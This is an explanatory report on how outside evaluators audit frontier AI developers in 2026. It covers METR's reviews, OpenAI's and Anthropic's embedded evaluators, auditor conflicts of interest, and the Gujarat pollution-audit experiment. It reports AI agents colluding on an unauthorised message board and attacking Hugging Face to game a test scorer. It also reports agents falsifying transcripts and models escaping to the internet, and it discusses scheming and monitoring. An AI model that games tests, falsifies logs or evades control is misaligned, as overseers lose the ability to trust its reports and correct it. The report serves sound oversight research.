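In 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 to find out whether it, or models that might soon follow it, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also uncovered many cases of cheating.

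METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" and said the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities and the monitoring results were not misleading.

METR could observe GPT-5's behaviour before release, but it relied on OpenAI for facts it couldn't observe. Precise written answers are better evidence than a general assurance because they create a record and leave the developer less room to claim later that it meant something else. But METR might have had no way to detect an honest mistake in OpenAI's answers. METR said extending the approach would take considerable work as models rapidly became more capable.

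METR's method still includes questioning the developer. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR staff read the unredacted report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. They judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though further analysis would have improved some parts.

To check some claims, METR now tests the safeguard directly, as David Rein did at Anthropic. METR's *Updates* page describes a similar three-week exercise, published in October 2026. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

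### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let three outsiders study what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked at its offices for a total of six days in July and August 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evidence they received included more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning.

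About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some tasks in the agents' hacking test were impossible by mistake, and many agents were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own servers.

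The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An auditor who relies on logs therefore has to consider whether either the company or the AI system under investigation has altered them.

The investigators' first visit lasted two days and was supposed to be the only one. OpenAI invited them back after they asked how it had assembled the data, and again after they pointed out that the data was incomplete. On the third visit, they learned that a term they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects was an agent's name. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have published a less complete account with at least one more mistake.

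Six days was not enough for people to read every transcript. At two hours per transcript, three people working eight hours a day would need more than 100 days. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also say their data was missing a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded late May, when an OpenAI team had seen models reach the internet. The scope also excluded the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The outside investigators could explain how the agents behaved, but not why OpenAI had failed to act on earlier warnings, which a regulator judging the company's candour would most want to know. They did not see OpenAI's own account before publication and did not confirm its claims.

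OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a broad description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They said OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

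The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review future inquiries into the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data. They could then, for example, repeat a test with only solvable tasks to see whether the agents still cheated.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report

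METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, with very different access for each. One part, on the risk from misaligned models, presents its argument as eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call the review, published on 20 October, "relatively lightweight". Reviewers in this position can find gaps in an argument or conclusions that go beyond the evidence presented, but they cannot tell whether Anthropic described its tests accurately or left out an inconvenient result. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but removed nothing,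 and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

A heading in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reads "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", apparently referring to this review. Mowshowitz himself called the Risk Report moderately encouraging "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Jurkovic and colleagues had to presume something similar, because they saw no evidence beyond the report.

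The other part concerns automated R&D, the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that capabilities advance dangerously fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

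This disagreement matters even though both sides thought the immediate risk was low, because a warning is useful only if it comes before the danger, and a developer that places itself below the threshold has less reason to prepare. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous Risk Report. An auditor that checks a company against its own policy therefore needs to check both whether the policy has changed and whether the company has met it.

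METR based its disagreement on far more evidence than Jurkovic and colleagues had. According to its own description, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and figures on computing power, and held about 15 interviews that left out particularly sensitive topics. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

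METR also said that its view of what might slow this progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. This is a good argument for deep access, because an equally honest evaluator that had stopped earlier might have reached a different conclusion.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details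 were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

McCandlish's reasons are plausible, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. A government could reduce this problem by reading the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz recommends that the US Congress ask for it and use a subpoena.

A critical review can also improve the disclosure. METR (2026) found that the evidence in the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the conclusion. By the time METR published its updated review, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

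Anthropic has since offered better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's members are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for a period with access to its systems or staff. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, they have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

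Anthropic has given up the right to block what METR's team publishes. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it agrees with the removals. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Evaluations described as independent can therefore differ widely in scope and in the evaluator's freedom to publish, even at one company.

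Neither review of the August report took place under the new terms. Jurkovic and colleagues started theirs before the announcement, and McCandlish said the work behind METR's November assessment was separate from the embedded programme.

### Do evaluations make developers look safer than they are?

Critics object that a developer can set an evaluator's scope, choose its data and edit its report, then take credit for inviting independent experts. Few people who see the headline will read the report's section on limitations. An evaluator that agrees to such terms may give the developer an unearned reputation for openness.

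In the earlier example of 1,000 releases, a release that passed a check that misses 30% of serious problems still had a 7% chance of having one. If the check misses 80%, that chance is about 17%. A reader who mistakes the weak check for the strong one will think the release is less than half as risky as it is.

Evaluators accept part of this criticism. METR stated early on that its pilot evaluations were not audits. In 2026, it ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) similarly says that the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability.

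In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may show only that training has taught the model to pass them. The claim about monitored reasoning is relatively easy to audit because it concerns whether something happened during training. The claim that the remaining risk is low is a judgement, so an auditor can check the evidence for it but cannot certify that it is right.

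Evaluators also reply that imperfect access produces information nobody would otherwise have. Without the three outsiders, the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face. METR believes the investigation set an excellent precedent, and the terms on offer have improved since. METR was still subject to a veto in the review published on 20 October, but its embedded team is not. Accepting limited terms may have helped METR get better ones, although public alarm over the summer's incidents probably helped at least as much.

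This defence is convincing as long as readers know what the evaluator was allowed to do. METR already puts a statement about redactions at the top of its reports. Every evaluator could also state who chose the scope, how long the work took, what the developer refused to provide and whether the developer could veto publication. Developers should have to repeat these facts whenever they cite the evaluation. If a company set the scope of a six-day investigation and then advertised it as a full independent audit of its safety, a court might well find the statement misleading under SB 53.

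## How independent are auditors from the developers they examine?

Frontier developers usually choose, and sometimes pay, the outsiders who examine them. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, since a harsh report might lose them the next job. It is hard to establish how often this makes AI auditors lenient, because a second outsider seldom gets to examine the same evidence. Economists have measured the problem in a large experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

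### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and water emissions, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

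The researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random to follow new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
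- Engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. The researchers call these repeat readings back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, the audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors also reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but back-checks found only 19% in that range. An invented reading in that range shows compliance without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly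 5%.

Factories under the new rules then reduced their pollution. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old rules. The dirtiest factories, which the regulator punishes most severely, made the largest cuts. This result is less secure than the result on honesty, because it is partly due to a few very high readings at factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

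Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The same firms became more truthful when the terms of the job changed, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. The pollution levels auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay, so that change probably had its own effect. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Back-checks provide only a weak incentive if factories can still hire the auditor with the most lenient reputation, and random assignment is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the work.

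### Which of these features AI auditing has

| Feature | Gujarat's new rules | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | Usually the developer |
| Who pays | A central pool | The developer in some cases, the evaluator's own donors in others |
| Resources | A fee that covers the work | Often too little time |
| Repeat checks by someone else | A random 20% of readings | No routine system |
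| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | Reputation only |

Evaluators are often short of time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It narrowed its plans and ended up with four business days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said developers often give evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

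Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who concealed the readings they had skipped, SecureBio published these details. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results, and some have published conclusions a developer would not welcome. METR, for example, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. But Gujarat's regulator learned how large its problem was only after somebody repeated the measurements. Nobody has re-examined a random sample of AI evaluations, so nobody knows how often evaluators soften their findings.

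Repeat checks would also be harder in AI than in pollution audits, because two careful evaluators may disagree about whether a model is misaligned without either being biased. In a pollution audit, a second laboratory can measure the smoke from the same chimney ten days later and compare the two readings. Someone checking an AI audit could still rerun the same tests on a saved copy of the model, or draw a new sample from the same logs.

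### Anthropic chooses Accenture

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its partner. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards.

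The evaluators are to have access "comparable to an employee's". They will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic says they can also check whether it keeps its safety commitments. This access goes well beyond testing a finished model, although Anthropic cautioned that many details were still being worked out.

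Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a commercial relationship. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that they were forming a joint business group to help companies adopt its Claude models, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude. A damning report from Faculty could therefore make it harder for other parts of Accenture to sell Claude. NPR noted that neither company's press release on the embedded evaluators mentioned this possible conflict of interest.

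Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small laboratory could its main client's. It also has a reputation with governments and other customers to protect. But the people who decide how to word a finding may care more about their own unit's largest contract than about the firm's total revenue.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture calls it an investment in AI safety, which could include many other things. Neither description includes the amount that will fund examinations of Anthropic itself.

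Anthropic's evaluation partnership with Accenture isn't exclusive. Anthropic planned to add other evaluators, METR's team has since joined, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Having several clients would make Accenture less dependent on any one of them, but would not necessarily remove its commercial conflict of interest. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture signed a sales partnership with OpenAI a few days before signing a similar one with Anthropic.

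### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had matched Amodei's promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, like METR, tests models for dangerous behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works.

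Apollo has the most detailed terms, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

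METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained using rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

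The table sets out the terms at both companies. Where an entry is "unclear", the published information does not settle the point.

| Evaluator | Scope | Payment | Contact with staff | Internal messages | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | Anthropic pays | Can speak directly to employees | Unclear | Unclear, though it can report incidents |
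| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access; full scope unclear | METR planned to use its own funds | Anthropic encourages staff to talk freely | Unclear | Yes; Anthropic can ask for narrow removals but has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Unclear | An approved list; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | No Slack | Two reports, with redactions for confidentiality |
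| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Unclear | No Slack | Yes, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI has approved | No Slack | Not on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Unclear | Unclear | No Slack | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

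OpenAI may be paying some of its assessors. According to the blog of Stan Ventures, a marketing firm and therefore a weak source, OpenAI has a policy of giving outside assessors money or subsidised computing power regardless of their results. If this policy also applies to the new programme, three of the four assessors could have a financial tie that they should disclose in their reports.

Goodfire acts more like a consultant than an auditor, since its findings are primarily for the OpenAI researchers who will use them to improve models. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but publishing a critical report about a possible future buyer would still be awkward.

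### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Many AI safety researchers told reporters they worry that OpenAI's new safety program won't be enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the program's four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees properly, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

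Access to a developer's Slack matters because employees mention things there in passing that they would never put in a report. An evaluator who could search OpenAI's internal messages might have learned about the escape that an OpenAI team saw in May 2026. With only the records OpenAI had selected, the evaluator would have had to guess that the escape had happened and ask for records of it.

The list of approved staff creates a similar problem. Suppose an engineer who is not on the list approaches Apollo because she thinks a monitoring system was switched off during a test. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. She can't raise the matter in confidence, so she may not raise it at all.

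Even if Apollo hears the engineer's account, it cannot publish information from the conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects readers from gossip and honest misunderstandings. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is useful, but readers may still not learn what the engineer said.

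Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or the need to protect intellectual property. These are legitimate reasons, but OpenAI decides when they apply, and some of the most important safety evidence is also commercially sensitive.

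Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies and commitments, which he considers a primary purpose of embedded evaluation. He still welcomes the programme as useful work with credible partners. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

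OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Its spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can seek formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models most important for checking its main safety claims.

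The lack of standards explains why terms differ among the four assessors, but not why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised. Anthropic also had no standard to follow, yet its terms for METR are considerably better. OpenAI has a stronger argument for limiting access on security grounds. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Unrestricted access to a company's messages would also expose far more than its safety work. OpenAI could reduce that risk by letting evaluators search only the channels of particular teams, on company computers.

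OpenAI's terms have improved since METR and Redwood Research tested its monitoring system in the summer. OpenAI staff accompanied the two evaluators on site, and the evaluators used devices that could not leave the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose the removals. Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

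### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced that it had chosen Accenture as an evaluator, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the researchers set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

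Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* suggests. A joint business group and training for 30,000 people would be significant by most definitions, though they are a small part of Accenture's work. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addresses a similar conflict in financial auditing by restricting the other services auditors can sell to companies they audit.

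The letter's condition on payment is hard to enforce. A contract may promise the same fee whatever the evaluator finds, but the developer still decides whether to offer another contract. If it stops hiring evaluators whose findings embarrass it, future work depends on findings even without a written rule. The signatories' reference to any "other reward" may cover this, but an outsider would have trouble proving why an evaluator wasn't rehired.

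### Dependence without payment

Refusing developers' money does not make an evaluator of frontier models fully independent, because it has little to study if every developer turns it away. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but it has disclosed that working with unreleased models, and using companies' products without paying for all the computing power, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

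Apollo Research has also worked with developers repeatedly. Its *Scheming research* lists assessments of Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for scheming and an early method for reducing it, both developed with Apollo. Apollo's new assignment at OpenAI covers much the same subject. If OpenAI now relies on those tests or that method, Apollo will be judging work it helped to produce.

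An evaluator that has a long relationship with a company knows its systems, so it wastes less time and asks better questions. But the relationship also makes the next invitation more valuable to the evaluator. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings of the same company was wider when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

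A little leniency can make an evaluation much less informative. In the earlier example of 1,000 releases, the check caught 140 of the 200 serious problems, so a release that passed still had a 7% chance of having one. Suppose the evaluator hopes to be invited back and describes half of the 140 problems it finds as acceptable. It then passes 130 problem releases along with the 800 good ones, and the chance doubles to 14%. The evaluator can do this without lying, by calling a worrying result "preliminary" or accepting the developer's explanation a little too readily.

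Personal ties may be harder to avoid than financial ones. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and it has disclosed that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of those companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety as well as AI evaluations, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

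An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year also has a reason to impress its managers now. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which usually make people wait before taking a job or assignment that would create a conflict. A long wait reduces the temptation to please a future employer, but it also discourages good people from becoming evaluators, because it keeps them out of some of the best-paid jobs in their field.

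Donors can also tie an evaluator to a developer. If someone who funds an evaluator also owns shares in a developer, a harsh report could reduce the donor's wealth, and the evaluator may know it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's ban on money from AI companies and their executives answers part of this criticism, but it does not by itself exclude investors or former employees. Evaluators could address this by publishing their large donors' holdings in AI companies. The issue will probably grow now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public and its early staff and investors can more easily turn their stakes into donations.

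Shared backgrounds may also bias an evaluator against a developer, or towards one developer and against its rivals. Sacks's complaint is partly about such bias. A regulator should therefore ask about an evaluator's ties to a developer's competitors as well as to the developer.

### Pooled funding

Anthropic accepts that its arrangement with Accenture should be temporary. It wants long-term funding to come from pooled or government sources and plans to work with evaluators under different arrangements until then, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

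A levy on developers' revenue could raise enough money without burdening them much. At 0.5%, it would raise about $175 million a year from OpenAI alone, based on the company's expected 2026 revenue of $35 billion. That is close to the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation. Developers should not run the fund, because they could then cut the budget of an evaluator that had criticised all of them.

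Paying evaluators from a pooled levy means their income no longer depends on satisfying any one client, but developers still control access to their models. A developer could pay its levy and still give a critical evaluator four days with a model and a friendlier one four months. METR has largely solved the payment problem by using its own funds, yet OpenAI was still able to narrow METR's assessment.

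### Assignment by a regulator

If a regulator chose the evaluator, a developer would gain nothing by favouring lenient ones, and critical evaluators would be protected from losing work. The European Commission can appoint independent experts, which comes close to this. The United States has no equivalent system for frontier models. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports a role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, in testing frontier systems and supporting independent assessment. CAISI could also keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them, if Congress gave it the authority.

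The regulator would have to limit each random draw to organisations qualified for that audit, since a biology laboratory can't audit a company's monitoring software. The draw in Gujarat was simpler because any certified auditor could measure smoke. Suppose eight organisations are qualified to examine a training run, but two do other business with the developer and the leader of a third used to work there. The regulator would draw at random from the other five. The developer could object to the auditor on specific grounds, such as a security risk, but not because it had been harsh in the past.

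If a government assigned evaluators to developers, the assignment would also have to specify minimum access, including time, logs and interviews. Without a right to that access, evaluators would still have to bargain with the company for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

### Rotation

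Gujarat prohibited audit firms from examining the same factory more than three years in a row, but its audits were still corrupt. Factories also chose the next auditor, so firms still gained from a reputation for leniency. In the United States, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of company auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

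Rotating evaluators would be an especially weak safeguard in AI because few of them can do the deepest work. METR has recently examined both Anthropic and OpenAI, so replacing it at one company might just mean sending it to another. Frequent changes would also lose knowledge that evaluators had built up. Even the three outsiders who studied the Hugging Face attack needed a third visit to correct a basic mistake. If a regulator requires rotation, it could have the old and new evaluators work together for a few months. It could also change the people who lead an assessment more often than the organisation that conducts it.

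### An audit standards board

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also put auditors of public companies under a private non-profit oversight body. According to Duflo and colleagues, this body decides who can perform audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. A similar body for frontier AI could define significant commercial business, how long someone must wait before joining a company they examined, and what an evaluator must disclose about its donors.

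AEF-1 shows the limits of a standard without an oversight board. SecureBio could compare the time it received with the standard's figure of 20 days, so readers could see how short the evaluation was. But nobody could make OpenAI provide more time. A board that supervised only evaluators would have the same weakness, because many of the restrictions come from the developer. The board would need the power to make developers provide access, or a regulator willing to do so on its behalf.

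The board would have its own conflicts of interest, since most people qualified to write AI audit standards have worked for developers or evaluators. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Members from fields such as nuclear safety and financial auditing would have relevant experience and fewer ties to AI companies.

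A board could also introduce the back-checks that AI auditing lacks, without waiting for a full system of pooled funding and assignment. If it re-examined one evaluation in five at random, an evaluator that always softened its findings would have an 89% chance of being re-examined at least once in ten assignments. The second team would need the first team's working papers, the same logs and a saved copy of the model, so the developer would have to preserve them after the first team left.

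## What does a named safety lead add to a disclosure?

Even an evaluator with deep access depends on a developer's employees to explain its records and mention problems that an outsider would not think to ask about. The developer could make one of those employees answer publicly for its statements by naming a safety lead, who is publicly responsible for its safety work or signs its safety statements. Some developers have a named safety lead but seldom attach that person's name to a particular claim, so the name does little to make the claim more believable.

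### Four things a name can supply

A named safety lead can give outsiders someone to hold liable, someone who knows the facts, a contact for auditors, and someone whose reputation would suffer if a statement proved false. These roles require different things from the person and the company, and one employee may not suit all of them.

A safety lead can be held personally liable only if a law or contract penalises the individual. SB 53's fines fall on the developer, so a safety lead who wrote a false statement would not have to pay them. It also makes little sense to punish someone who could only advise. If the chief executive releases a model against the safety lead's advice, the chief executive is the better person to hold liable. A prosecutor would then have to prove what the chief executive knew, which is difficult unless the company records what its staff told them.

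To know the facts, a safety lead needs access to test results and incident records, and time to read them and question the teams that produced them. Even insiders can find it hard to learn the facts. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former OpenAI employee said that information about safety procedures was so divided between teams that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. A lead in that position could sign a false statement while believing it was true.

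An auditor needs a contact who replies, can obtain documents from other departments, and has a deputy to cover absences. The contact doesn't need to be famous or legally liable. Lama Ahmad, whom Boise State Public Radio identifies as OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, has roughly this role. A contact could become a gatekeeper, however, so that auditors hear only what the company wants to pass on.

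Reputation is the most demanding of the four. It works only if outsiders already trusted the safety lead, the lead has seen the evidence, and later events or records could show that they were wrong. The first condition matters because an unknown person has little reputation to lose, and the second because a respected scientist who has read only a summary is vouching for evidence they haven't examined.

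The last condition rules out many of the statements that matter most. Suppose a safety lead says that each release carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the true risk is 5%. There would still be about a 60% chance of ten releases in a row without a disaster, compared with about 90% if the lead were right, so a clean record would hardly show that the lead was wrong. It is much better for the lead to sign a statement such as "we ran these 40 tests and have reported every result", because an auditor can check it against the company's files.

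### How much a signature could change the odds

In the earlier example of 1,000 releases, developers described 980 as safe, and 180 of those, or 18%, had a serious problem. Suppose each statement needs the safety lead's signature. The leads know about the problem in 120 of the 180 cases and refuse to sign in half of those. They always sign when there is no problem. Signed statements cover 800 sound releases and 120 with a problem, so the share of releases with a problem falls from 18% of those described as safe to 13% of those with a signed statement.

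If the leads refused whenever they knew of a problem, the chance would fall to 7%, the same as after an outside check that misses 30% of problems. If they knew about all 180 problems but still signed half the time, the chance would be 10%. A signature therefore adds most when the lead is both well informed and willing to refuse. It adds nothing if, before anyone outside notices, the developer can replace a lead who refuses with one who signs, because the chance then returns to 18%.

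### The posts that exist

Developers describe who is responsible for safety decisions mainly in their safety frameworks. The table uses OpenAI's documents and four frameworks from 2025: version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the details of its safety lead role may have changed.

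| Developer | Post or body | Powers | Reports to | Public signature required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves training and release decisions with the chief executive; interprets the policy; receives reports of breaches | Must tell the board about serious breaches | No |
| OpenAI | Head of safety | Oversees the leaders of research on cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks | Unclear since a reorganisation in July 2026 | No |
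| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Judges capabilities and safeguards, then makes recommendations | OpenAI's leadership, which decides | No |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council | Review and approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold | Company management | No |
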